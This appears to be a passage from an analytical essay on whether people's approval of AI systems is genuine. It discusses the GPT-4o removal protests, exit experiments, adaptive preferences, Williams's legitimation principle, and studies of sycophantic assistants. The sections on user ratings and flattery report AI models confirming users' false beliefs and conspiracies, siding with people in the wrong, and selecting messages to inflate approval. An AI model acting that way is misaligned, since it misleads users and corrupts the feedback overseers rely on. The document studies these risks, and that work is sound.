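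Liking and wanting the AI rose together for 45.2% of participants, but 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less. These people might well have kept using it, so anyone who measured approval by use would have missed that they liked it less.

The 23% figure probably overstates the problem. The warmer versions produced only about one more such person per 23 users than the colder ones, so many people fitted the pattern even when the AI made no special effort to befriend them. Sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access, and people are often sad when something ends.

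Interrupting people's use of a system is a more direct way to find out what their continued use means. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, ran a randomised experiment in which Facebook users deactivated their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The users spent more time with family and friends, watched more television alone, knew less about the news and reported higher well-being. Afterwards they used Facebook less and put a lower money value on it, so they seem to have overestimated what it was worth to them. But in an earlier abstract of the study, the researchers noted that people still valued Facebook enough to suggest that it benefited them substantially.

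### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who wanted to keep using GPT-4o protested, and the company brought it back within days. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good. It explained that newer models now had the warmth and creative support users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

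*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that attachment research supports reading the protests as grief rather than a rational judgement about lost capabilities. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If so, an AI could become hard to remove even if it threatened no one, and a petition to save it would be weak evidence of its merits.

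People who grieve for a model can also have good reasons for wanting to keep it. Wu analysed 61,846 public posts with the hashtag #keep4o, of which 22,879 gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes. About 37% of these mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. Each post could count towards two reasons.

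In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first protests. One person had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Another wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." A client who lost a good accountant overnight might reasonably make both complaints.

Critics also objected to how OpenAI handled the withdrawal. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused the company of breaking promises about how long the model would remain available and of failing to give plenty of notice. A petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, asked for a setting to let customers keep the old model. After the first removal, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* had argued that people need at least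 several months to switch models.

Some users did not think they could move to another service at all. Lai quotes one who wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* noted that the model would remain available through the API, its service for developers. But according to Wu, OpenAI soon removed the API version that matched the later GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the newest fixed version left dated from November 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, describes users who tried to recreate the model themselves. In a sense this was a way to leave, but probably only for people with the skill and time to do it.

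The protests are better evidence of sincere approval than ordinary use, because people who chose GPT-4o after August 2025 could have used GPT-5 instead. But the protests can't show how widespread that approval was. The posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged about ten posts each. OpenAI's figure of 0.1% is also hard to interpret, because it appears to count all users, even though the company had restored the model only for paying users.

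The protesters approved of the AI, but many did not approve of the company that controlled it. The most common theme in Wu's sample was how OpenAI had responded to the dispute and whether users could trust the company. The prisoners at Jackson similarly praised the research and criticised the prison. An overseer would be wrong to count these users' love for GPT-4o as support for OpenAI's power over it.

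### An exit test

The district's council can find out what residents would say if they had a way out by giving some of them one. Interviews with men who had left the Walla Walla programme would have been a crude version of this test. A better version would go as follows:

1. An outside body chooses 1,000 residents at random and randomly assigns half of them to receive an offer.
2. It tells these 500 people that they can use a staffed office instead of the AI, with the same entitlements, similar waiting times and no loss of their place in any queue. They can switch back whenever they like.
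3. Two weeks later, before most of them have used the office, it asks both groups confidentially whether they approve of the AI.
4. After six months, it asks both groups again.

Suppose 90% of the comparison group approve both times. If approval in the offer group is only 75% after two weeks, the offer has changed people's answers, which suggests that fear or dependence had kept some of them from saying they disapproved. If approval is still 90% after two weeks but falls to 75% after six months, people have probably learned from the office that they could get better service. Their earlier approval was sincere but poorly informed. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on a 15-point difference is about 5 points.

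The outside body should survey everyone who received the offer, even those who never visit the office. If it surveyed only the people who stayed with the AI, approval could rise simply because the critics had left. Researchers often estimate an offer's effect on those who accept it by taking the difference between people who did and didn't receive the offer, then dividing by the share who accepted. That would be a mistake here, because a tenant who stays with the AI may still speak more freely once she knows she could leave.

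The office also has to stay open after the survey ends. If it closed after six months, a tenant who expected to go back to the AI would still have a reason to please it. The council should let these 500 people keep using the office for several years, which would cost much less than reopening it to everyone.

Letting scattered individuals leave can't show whether people stay with the AI only because everyone around them uses it. To learn what residents would think if nobody around them used it, the council would have to offer the alternative to whole neighbourhoods, chosen at random.

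An AI companion is harder to test because there may be no close substitute. Researchers could offer a random group of users a four-week break, along with something else to do in the evenings, such as a local club. They should let people return at any time, since a sudden break could be dangerous for someone who relies on the companion in a crisis.

### Dependence or real loss

Some people who try the alternative will miss the AI or go back to it. Suppose Omar goes back because the office took nine days to renew a prescription that the AI used to renew overnight. He had lost something useful. Suppose Ruth got her prescriptions on time but felt anxious without the AI's nightly messages, though she says she no longer enjoys them much. Her case looks more like the wanting without liking that Kirk and colleagues measured.

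An interviewer should ask people what they missed about the AI and check their answers against the records. It would also help to ask whether they would want a friend to start using it. Distress at losing the AI doesn't by itself prove dependence. People mourn friends who did them only good, and a woman who loses her only confidant has lost something real even if the confidant was an AI. Distress that fades doesn't prove dependence either, because people also get over real losses.

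A better check is to improve the alternative. If Omar happily moves back to the office once it renews prescriptions overnight, he was returning to the AI for its speed. If Ruth returns to the AI no matter what the office offers, she may be dependent on it, or she may value something that only this AI provides, as Rui's user did. An overseer who can't tell which should give her return little weight as evidence of approval or dependence.

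Six months may also be too short for residents who have spent ten years adjusting to the AI, because experiments suggest that taking away people's ability to leave a system can raise their support for it. A council about to introduce such an AI should therefore run the test before it closes its old housing office.

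## Approval produced by the power it supports

People seem to think better of a system once they believe they can't leave it. *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo* (Laurin, Shepherd and Kay, 2010) reports three experiments. People who read that their country was difficult to leave defended its legitimacy more strongly, even on subjects unrelated to emigration, such as gender relations. An experiment about the participants' university had a similar result. If the district's residents react in the same way, the council could raise the AI's approval by closing the old housing office, without improving the service.

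These residents would be neither lying nor afraid. An overseer needs to know how large this effect is and whether approval should count when the power it supports helped produce it.

### Experiments on people who cannot leave

The experiments were small. *People Who Cannot Escape a System*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes one with 28 Canadian women. Some read that moving abroad would become easier over the next few years, and others read that it would become harder. They all then read a passage about gender inequality.

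Laurin (2008), in *Perceptions of Inevitability and the Motivated Rationalization of Social Inequality*, describes closely related experiments. In one, Canadians who read that leaving would be difficult were less willing to support programmes for disadvantaged people, averaging 5.35 compared with 6.00 in the other group. Laurin treats low support as a defence of the system, because supporting such a programme means admitting there is an inequality to correct. The difference is large, about one standard deviation, but only about 35 people took part, so the true effect could easily be half that size.

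People might also infer that a country is good if it is hard to leave. Laurin tested this possibility with 62 Canadian women. Half read that Canada was hard to leave, and half read the same about Germany. They then learned that male graduates in one of the two countries had starting salaries 20% higher than female graduates, and rated two explanations for the gap from 1 to 9.

| Where the pay gap was | Explanation | Average if Canada was hard to leave | Average if Germany was hard to leave |
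|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Unfairness in society | 5.50 | 6.75 |
| Canada | Genuine differences between men and women | 5.35 | 4.36 |
| Germany | Unfairness in society | 6.69 | 6.08 |
| Germany | Genuine differences between men and women | 3.13 | 4.14 |

Women who read that Canada was hard to leave were less likely to blame Canadian society for the Canadian gap. Laurin found no reliable effect on how they explained the German gap, and concludes that people defend only the system they are stuck in. But women who read that Germany was hard to leave rated genuine differences a point higher as an explanation for the German gap, about the same as the corresponding change for Canada. That fits an explanation Laurin rejects, that people simply infer that inescapable systems are fair, and the study had too few participants to rule it out.

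An overseer could still use the design. Researchers could show residents a record of slow repairs, telling half that it came from their own district and the rest that it came from a town with a different AI. If the second group blames the AI but the first blames careless tenants, the first group may be defending a system they can't escape. They may also know something about their neighbours, so the researchers should check the record for other causes of the delay.

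### Experiments on dependence

Van der Toorn, Tyler and Jost (2011) studied dependence more directly in *More than fair*. According to van der Toorn's summary in *the legitimation of inequality*, participants made highly dependent on an authority judged their outcomes more favourably than less dependent participants did, although the outcomes were identical. Their views of the authority's legitimacy statistically mediated this difference. A resident's satisfaction with her flat may therefore depend partly on how much she needs the system that allocated it. Surveyors could visit the flat and compare its condition with her rating.

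Evidence from ordinary life is consistent with this but weaker. In *A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification*, van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues (2015) found that in a representative sample of US employees, those who depended more on their jobs financially tended to see their supervisors as more legitimate. Perhaps need made them more accepting, but people with good supervisors may also stay longer and come to rely more on the income. Leiden University describes an experiment in which prompting people to feel powerless increased their support for the social system. Psychologists have had trouble reproducing many effects of such prompts, so this result deserves only modest weight.

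A survey experiment in the Netherlands, France, Poland, Ukraine and Russia had the opposite result. Its 2,677 participants read about a government that distributed aid after a flood, and they considered the government less legitimate when dependence on it was greater. People in desperate need may hold an authority to a higher standard. This sample was far larger than those in Laurin's experiments, so an overseer should not assume that dependence always inflates approval, or subtract a fixed amount from the district's 92% to correct for it.

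Whether a restriction seems final may explain some of the disagreement. Laurin et al. found that people came to value a freedom less when a restriction on it was certain. When the same restriction had a small chance of never taking effect, people valued the freedom more and liked the restriction less. If residents react this way, approval of the AI could dip while the council is debating its renewal and rise once the AI becomes permanent, even if the service stays the same. The council should therefore survey residents before and after the decision. A rise before anyone has noticed a change in the service would be poor evidence that the AI is good.

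### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used this story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to fit limited options. The fox has stopped wanting the grapes, so even a secret ballot would record that he is content.

Elster distinguishes this process from two others that can look the same. People sometimes knowingly train themselves to want less, as the Stoics recommended, but the fox's preference changes without his noticing. People also learn from experience. Someone who has lived in both a city and a village may prefer the village because she knows what each is like. She will probably still prefer it when she is free to move back to the city, whereas the fox's preference would probably reverse if he could reach the grapes.

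An exit offer does the same for the district's residents. If a tenant has told herself that human housing officers are useless, and changes her mind soon after learning she could see one, her earlier opinion was probably adaptive. But a tenant who was hiding her dislike of the AI might give the same two answers.

Martha Nussbaum criticises adaptive preferences for their content. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes women in rural India who lacked clean water and enough food but did not consider their situation unhealthy until a government programme told them about better conditions. She compares people's lives with a list of things that everyone should be able to have and do, including good health and some control over their surroundings. By that standard, the women's contentment did not justify leaving them without clean water. Similarly, an overseer can conclude that damp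 flats are unfit without first explaining how the tenants came to accept them.

A list like this could also help officials overrule anyone who lives differently from them. Serene Khader addresses this danger in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), arguing that a person with an adaptive preference usually still has the ability to judge.

A person who approves of an AI's control may be making the best bargain available to her. Khader treats a preference as suspect if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions, and would probably change under better ones. She wants outsiders to test that suspicion by talking with the person. Suppose a tenant approves of the AI's constant monitoring of her flat because monitored flats get faster repairs. An overseer who asks what she would choose if everyone got fast repairs may learn that she never liked the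 monitoring. The overseer can then give her approval less weight as evidence of genuine support, while still taking her account of the bargain seriously.

### Williams's principle

The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a rule for approval that power has shaped. His critical theory principle holds that acceptance of a justification for power does not count if the coercive power itself produced the acceptance. Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, places it within Williams's wider theory, in which a state must offer an acceptable justification to each person it rules. A tyrant who keeps order through terror has only recreated the problem that politics is meant to solve. The argument runs roughly as follows:

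1. Anyone who claims authority over people, rather than mere force, owes them a justification they can accept.
2. Their acceptance supports the justification only if they have some reason for it that does not depend on trusting the power holder.
3. If the power holder's own power is the only cause of their acceptance, they have no such reason.
4. Their acceptance therefore does not support the justification.

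Williams imagines disadvantaged people questioning what they have learned. They believe in the system's justice because their instructors taught them to, and they trust those instructors because the system gave them authority. Residents of the district would be in this position if their only reason for believing the housing queue was fair was that the AI told them so, and they trusted the AI only because of its own reports about its accuracy.

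The queue may still be fair, since a claim can be true even if people believe it for a bad reason. Williams wrote about cases where power is the *sole* reason for someone's belief, but most residents have also seen how quickly their neighbours got homes, so a strict reading of him would exclude very little approval. An overseer would do better to ask how much of the approval comes from the AI's influence.

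### Whether the principle detects domination

As a political realist, Williams wanted to derive standards for politics from politics itself instead of from a prior moral theory. His theory depends on the difference between political rule and domination, and he meant the principle to expose "more subtle forms of coercion". Aytac argues that the principle also applies to other things.

Aytac imagines a ruler who discriminates against a group of outsiders. This makes the insiders identify strongly with her, and they accept her justification out of loyalty. Her power produced their acceptance, so it fails the principle, but she exercised that power over the outsiders. He compares the insiders to a citizen who feels safer, and perhaps becomes careless, after a police officer arrests an attacker. The officer's power influenced the citizen without coercing her.

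One reply is that the insiders have lost something too, because they can no longer judge without bias. Aytac answers that domination requires an imbalance between the powerful and the people they rule, and that this ruler may share the insiders' bias. He would therefore discount people's acceptance of a power only if that power alone produced it and someone exercises the power over them, directly or indirectly. The revised principle still covers indoctrination in compulsory schools and censorship that leaves rulers better informed than their subjects.

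Suppose the district's AI favours long-standing residents over newcomers, and the long-standing residents approve out of loyalty. Aytac's revision may correctly imply that nobody has dominated them. But they would approve whether or not the system was fair, so their approval is poor evidence that it is. The original principle works better for judging whether approval is evidence of fairness. There may also be an imbalance of information that Aytac's example lacks, because the supplier can see from its records whom the AI favours and the residents can't.

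Hall (2015), in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*, defends the wider theory against critics who think it relies on hidden moral claims, assumes too much consensus and has an unrealistic view of political rule. He argues that they misdescribe what Williams demands of a state. If Hall is right, an overseer doesn't have to settle which moral theory is true before asking for a justification that residents could accept. His defence doesn't solve Aytac's problem of how to tell when acceptance is tainted. Aytac also quotes Hall's view that an order is legitimate with respect to the people to whom it can be legitimated. On that view, approval from 92% of residents would not show that the order is legitimate with respect to the newcomers among the other 8%.

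### Good government also produces approval

If people approve of an AI because it found them good homes in three weeks, its power produced their approval, but they also have an excellent reason to approve. A principle that discounted all such approval would make good government impossible to recognise.

Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, makes a similar objection using the example of education. States decide what children learn, and schools also teach habits of obedience. Pupils may learn Boyle's law in physics under some compulsion too, but that doesn't make the law false or their acceptance of it invalid. Newey sees no obvious reason to treat political norms differently.

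A pupil can check Boyle's law by squeezing a sealed syringe and measuring the pressure, so a school that taught the wrong law would risk being found out. An overseer can test approval by asking whether the process that produced it would have produced it just as readily if the system were bad. Approval that people give because the AI housed them quickly passes this test, since a slow system could not have won it that way. But a teacher could say that any system is always fair, so approval that comes from such a lesson fails.

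An AI can also mislead residents with true statements. Suppose it tells them about repair times only on streets where repairs are fast. Its messages are accurate, but they would be reassuring even if most repairs were slow. Auditors could test for this by taking a copy of the AI and giving it records from an invented district with terrible service. If the copy's messages are as reassuring as the ones residents receive, residents have learned little from theirs.

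An AI can also weaken people's ability to judge it without stating a falsehood. If it discourages residents from comparing experiences with their neighbours, its faults become harder to find. It can help residents find those faults by explaining its ranking, showing them the strongest criticism of that ranking and telling them how to appeal.

Newey could reply that this works better for facts than for values. A syringe can't show whether families should rank above single people in a housing queue. Residents can still hear arguments from both sides, but someone has to decide which arguments deserve a hearing, and Newey thinks people's political views will shape that decision. That seems right. The principle can identify approval that would have appeared whatever the AI did, but it can't provide a neutral standard for every political disagreement.

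### Three tests of authenticity

An overseer can ask how a person's approval arose, whether the person would still approve after learning this, or whether they would approve without the AI's influence. Williams's writing supports the second test, since he says people who discover that power is the only source of a belief have no reason to keep it. Newey thinks he relies on the third. The tests give different results for these four residents, all of whom approve of the AI.

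| Resident | Acceptable origin? | Survives disclosure? | Would exist without the influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena read an independent audit that the AI sent her | Yes | Yes | No, she would never have seen the audit |
| Tomas saw only messages chosen to raise his approval | No | No, he feels deceived | No |
| Grace saw the same messages, and shrugs when she learns why | No | Yes | No |
| Idris saw them too, but already approved because of his own good experience | Partly | Yes | Yes |

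The third test wrongly rejects Lena's approval, because the AI influenced her by giving her a good reason. The second may wrongly accept Grace's approval. She might have considered the matter carefully, or years of reassurance might have left her unable to take it seriously. The first test could lead an overseer to dismiss Idris's approval because of messages that made no difference to him.

The third test is also hard to apply to one person. Newey points out that if a regime had not indoctrinated someone as a child, that person would reject the regime in some imaginable lives and accept it in others. If an AI tutor has taught a woman since she was six, what she would think without the tutor depends on who would have taught her instead. A randomised exit offer can answer a narrower question, but its result describes the group rather than any one resident.

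The effect of disclosure is easier to test. An outside body could send 500 randomly chosen residents a letter explaining how the AI selects its messages, and ask them a week later whether they approve of the AI. If 70% do, compared with 90% of residents who received no letter, the letter has lowered approval by 20 points. But an alarming letter might lower approval of anything. The outside body could check this by sending other residents an equally alarming letter about how the library selects its messages, and measuring how far approval of the library falls.

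### Someone who chooses to defer

Some people knowingly let an AI decide for them. Suppose Samuel asks his bank to compare 40 of his past investment choices with what an AI recommended at the time. The AI's recommendations did better in 31 cases, so he lets the AI manage his pension.

The origin of Samuel's approval is good, because the bank has no stake in the AI and he could have rejected the result. His approval survives disclosure, since he already knows why he defers. The third test makes sense only if it removes improper influences, such as flattery, and leaves the AI's good record in place. Samuel would not defer to the AI without that record, but the record is his reason for deferring. If the AI had chosen the 40 cases itself, his approval would look much worse.

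Over time, Samuel's approval may become weaker evidence of how well the AI performs. After five years without making an investment decision, he may be unable to tell whether the AI is still doing well. He could ask the bank to repeat the comparison each year, or make a few small decisions himself before seeing the AI's advice. His original decision can still give the AI permission to act, even when his later satisfaction is weak evidence of its performance.

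Deference also affects how an overseer should count opinions. Suppose 300 residents each ask the district's AI whether to support its renewal, and vote as it advises. Their votes then repeat the AI's opinion of itself 300 times. The residents are still entitled to vote this way, and their votes may help give the AI permission to continue, but as evidence of its good conduct, the 300 votes are worth little more than one.

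### Two developers' standards

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published standards that apply to this kind of reliance. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes how the company wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. It accepts reliance on Claude that the person "would endorse on reflection". For instance, a user who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is not in their interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

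The constitution also warns against paternalism and says users have the right to make decisions within their own lives. To avoid imposing its own idea of a good life, Claude can draw on widely shared judgements, such as that flattery and isolation harm people and that moralising is disrespectful.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) makes human agency one of five values for its models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes guidance that the model should consider how users might respond to more information or time to think. The model can point out, for instance, that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction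 of what the user might eventually decide as "a decision the ...".

The two standards agree on easy cases, such as the angry email, and could differ on harder ones. Suppose a man asks an AI to make all his everyday choices, and would still want this after careful thought. The constitution's sentence about reliance would allow this, but the constitution's concern for his long-term wellbeing might not. OpenAI's agency value counts against an arrangement that weakens his ability to choose, even if he endorses it. But OpenAI also tells the model not to replace his judgement with its own, so the model would probably raise the concern and then do as he asked. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

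Both documents state how the developers want a model to behave towards its users, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match. Neither would allow a council to treat a model's prediction of what residents would endorse as the residents' approval.

### Who decides what reflection would yield

If an AI predicted that residents would, on reflection, endorse its power, it would be judging its own case. Residents could rely on the prediction only if they already trusted the AI, which is the circularity Williams describes. The AI's developer has a commercial interest in the answer. Philosophers and officials may be more independent, but Newey warns that people who talk about what reasonable, fully informed people would accept often end up recommending their own views.

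It is safer to give people a real chance to reflect and then ask them. The outside body that sends the disclosure letters could let the supplier and its critics check the text, offer each resident an independent adviser, and wait a few weeks before asking. It should decide in advance how it will interpret the results. Otherwise officials who dislike the AI could keep asking for more reflection until approval fell, and its supporters could stop as soon as approval rose.

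Some residents will decline to reflect, or will reflect and still approve for reasons an overseer finds weak. The overseer can give their approval less weight as evidence, but shouldn't replace it with a guess about what wiser versions of them would say. Reflection may change little for the woman whose AI tutor has taught her since she was six, because she will examine the AI using habits of thought it helped to form. People taught by parents and schools are in a similar position, and nobody concludes that their opinions are worthless. Her opinion should count as her own, but the council would also need to hear from people who learned to judge such systems elsewhere.

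## What user ratings of AI assistants show

People who rate a chatbot's responses with a thumbs up or thumbs down usually have nothing to fear from it, so their ratings can show how well approval tracks good conduct when nobody is under threat. Sharma and colleagues published the largest study of this in January 2026, using conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

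### Three kinds of distortion

Sharma and colleagues wanted to know how often an AI assistant risks leaving people with false beliefs, values that are not their own, or actions that do not fit their values. They illustrate these risks with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest:

- **Reality distortion:** the AI leads her to believe that the forest is only degraded scrubland.
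- **Value judgement distortion:** she knows the facts, but the AI pressures her, without her noticing, into putting economic needs above protecting the forest.
- **Action distortion:** she knows the facts and wants to protect the forest, but she lets the AI write her public comment, which fails to express her view.

Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly rated the potential for each distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. An AI that doesn't correct a mistaken statistic has mild potential to distort beliefs, and one that confirms a user's delusion about a government plot has severe potential. For values and actions, the rating depends largely on how much the user hands over to the AI, so someone who lets an AI make many of her decisions could count as a severe case even if its advice is excellent. Sharma and colleagues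 accept that deferring to an AI is not harmful in itself.

They also looked for four amplifying factors, which they expected to make distortion more likely:

- **Authority projection:** the user treats the AI as a superior, in severe cases calling it "Master" and asking its permission for routine decisions.
- **Attachment:** the user forms a strong emotional bond with the AI, for example by treating it as a spouse.
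- **Reliance and dependency:** the user struggles to get through the day without the AI.
- **Vulnerability:** the user is in distress, such as a mental health crisis, a bereavement or severe isolation.

### How common the risks were

The researchers took a random sample of about 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small AI model discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and a larger one classified the remaining 110,233. The researchers checked the larger model by comparing its labels with one person's labels for 50 conversations. On a four-level scale, the labels matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. A one-level error can turn a mild case into a moderate one, so the rates are approximate.

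About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* calls this the rate of "reality distortion", but the figure covers conversations that could have distorted someone's beliefs, whether or not they did. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations showed a severely vulnerable user.

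About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software development. Because software accounted for around 40% of all conversations, an overall average would understate the risk in subjects such as relationships. The risk also generally rose with each amplifying factor, such as vulnerability or attachment. This doesn't prove that these factors cause distortion, since people in a crisis may also ask the questions that an AI is most likely to handle badly.

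Signs of actual distortion were less common, appearing in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. The researchers found none for value judgements. Some users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed. Others sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret following an AI's advice never tell it.

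When Anthropic announced the study, it described AI's influence on people's personal lives as helpful in the vast majority of cases. The study doesn't show whether this is true, because the researchers looked for signs of harm and did not measure benefits.

### Which conversations people liked

Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. The share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and also among those with the same potential to distort value judgements or to distort actions.

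The ratings differed more when distortion seemed to have actually happened. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still received more thumbs-up than average, but those with signs of distorted actions or value judgements received far fewer. Sharma and colleagues point out that users often expressed regret in this second group. Ratings therefore reflect harm mainly when users recognise it. A man who sends his former partner a message written by an AI, and finds that she has blocked him, knows that something went wrong, whereas a man whom the AI has convinced that his colleagues are spying on him thinks it has told him the truth.

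The method produces some of this contrast. The classifier detected distorted actions partly by looking for regret, and people rarely praise a conversation they regret. It detected false beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which satisfied people make. The result for value judgements is especially weak, because the researchers had no confirmed example to test that classifier on. But the lesson doesn't depend on these statistics alone, since people can't lower their rating for an error they haven't noticed.

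The same thing could happen in the district. If the AI wrongly but politely tells a tenant that she doesn't qualify for a larger flat, she may give it five stars. Her rating would be more informative if the council asked for it after an independent adviser had checked whether she qualified.

### How far to trust the ratings

Users rated whole conversations, so the ratings don't show which answers pleased them. They saw only one answer to each question, and might have preferred a more careful one. They also chose whether to leave a rating, and someone who feels that Claude helped her through a terrible night may be more likely to leave one than someone who asked it for a recipe.

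Timing could also explain part of the result. The thumbs-up rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and risky conversations became more common during 2025. Suppose 2% of rated conversations were risky in the earlier month and 6% in the later one, and within each month users liked risky conversations exactly as much as others. Over both months, risky conversations would receive about 81% thumbs-up, compared with 78% for all conversations, because more of them came from the later month. Sharma and colleagues report no adjustment for this.

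Even if we take the difference at face value, a single rating is weak evidence of whether a conversation is risky. Suppose 5% of conversations are risky, and users give a thumbs-up to 85% of those and 79.5% of the rest. By Bayes' rule, a thumbs-up then raises the probability that a conversation is risky from 5% to only 5.3%, so an overseer couldn't treat it as either a warning or reassurance.

### What a preference model rewarded

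Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, which predicts people's choices during training, gives higher scores to answers that encourage distortion. They did this in four steps:

1. An AI wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited such an answer, for example by asking the AI to confirm a suspicion or make a decision.
2. The researchers kept the 360 that most often drew such answers from a model they had instructed to validate users and tell them what to do.
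3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 360 prompts 32 times, and another model marked the answers that supported distortion.
4. The preference model chose the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger groups of these answers.

The preference model chose answers that supported distortion about as often in large groups as in small ones. If it had strongly favoured those answers, it would have chosen them more often as the groups grew. This is less worrying than the thumbs-up results, but the model did little to discourage such answers even though Anthropic had trained it to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. The prompts were artificial, and the researchers admit that the model marking the answers was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest preference in either direction.

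An example from Sharma and colleagues shows how hard it is to decide which answers are bad. A user who has a report due at five, has not eaten and can't think straight asks the AI to decide what she should do. One answer tells her to eat immediately and then work for 45 minutes. Another gives much the same advice but asks which option sounds more doable. The preference model scored the first answer 0.838 and the second −0.139, and Sharma and colleagues present the first as supporting disempowerment. But she had asked for a decision, the advice was sensible, and she would probably still be glad of it the next day. They acknowledge that people's ratings may partly reflect a lasting wish to defer. Some of the suspicious-looking approval in their data may therefore be genuine endorsement.

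### Experiments on flattery

Experiments can provide the comparison that the thumbs-up data lacked, because researchers decide which answer each person sees. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied AI that flatters people by telling them they acted rightly. They first showed that such flattery is common by giving 11 AI models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all the chosen posts, other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

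They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of these posts and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the AI to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, according to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

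After these live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering AI judged themselves more in the right than the other group did, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the quality of its answers 9% higher, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. They also trusted its competence and integrity more. Many participants across the experiments called the flattering AI "objective" or "fair".

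In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a human had written the reply. These people rated the reply more highly than those who thought it came from an AI, but flattery changed both groups' opinions of the conflict about equally. Labeling an answer as AI-written is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery.

The word "dependence" in the paper's title overstates the evidence. Participants said whether they would use the AI again for similar questions, which does not show that they would lose anything important without it.

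The experiments also had no neutral AI for comparison. The other version disapproved of what the user had done, so people may have rated it lower because they dislike criticism rather than because they like flattery. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

### Flattery compared with neutral answers

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked 500 people to discuss a personal problem briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, without telling them which was which. To make the neutral version, they had a second AI remove any approving language from its replies. Asked which AI they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it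 were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Feeling understood is a real benefit, but an overseer would be mistaken to treat these choices as judgments about the advice.

In another experiment, with 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering AI did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with the neutral AI did. Some of the change in judgement that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the disapproving AI, which perhaps made people doubt themselves. This is uncertain because the two studies asked different questions.

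Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, most of whom had 12 conversations with one version of the AI. Users of the flattering version consistently found the conversations more helpful, but they reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives than users of the neutral version, averaging 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They spent no less time with other people. Ratings collected only at the end of each conversation would not have shown the difference in social satisfaction.

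### When more flattery earned no more approval

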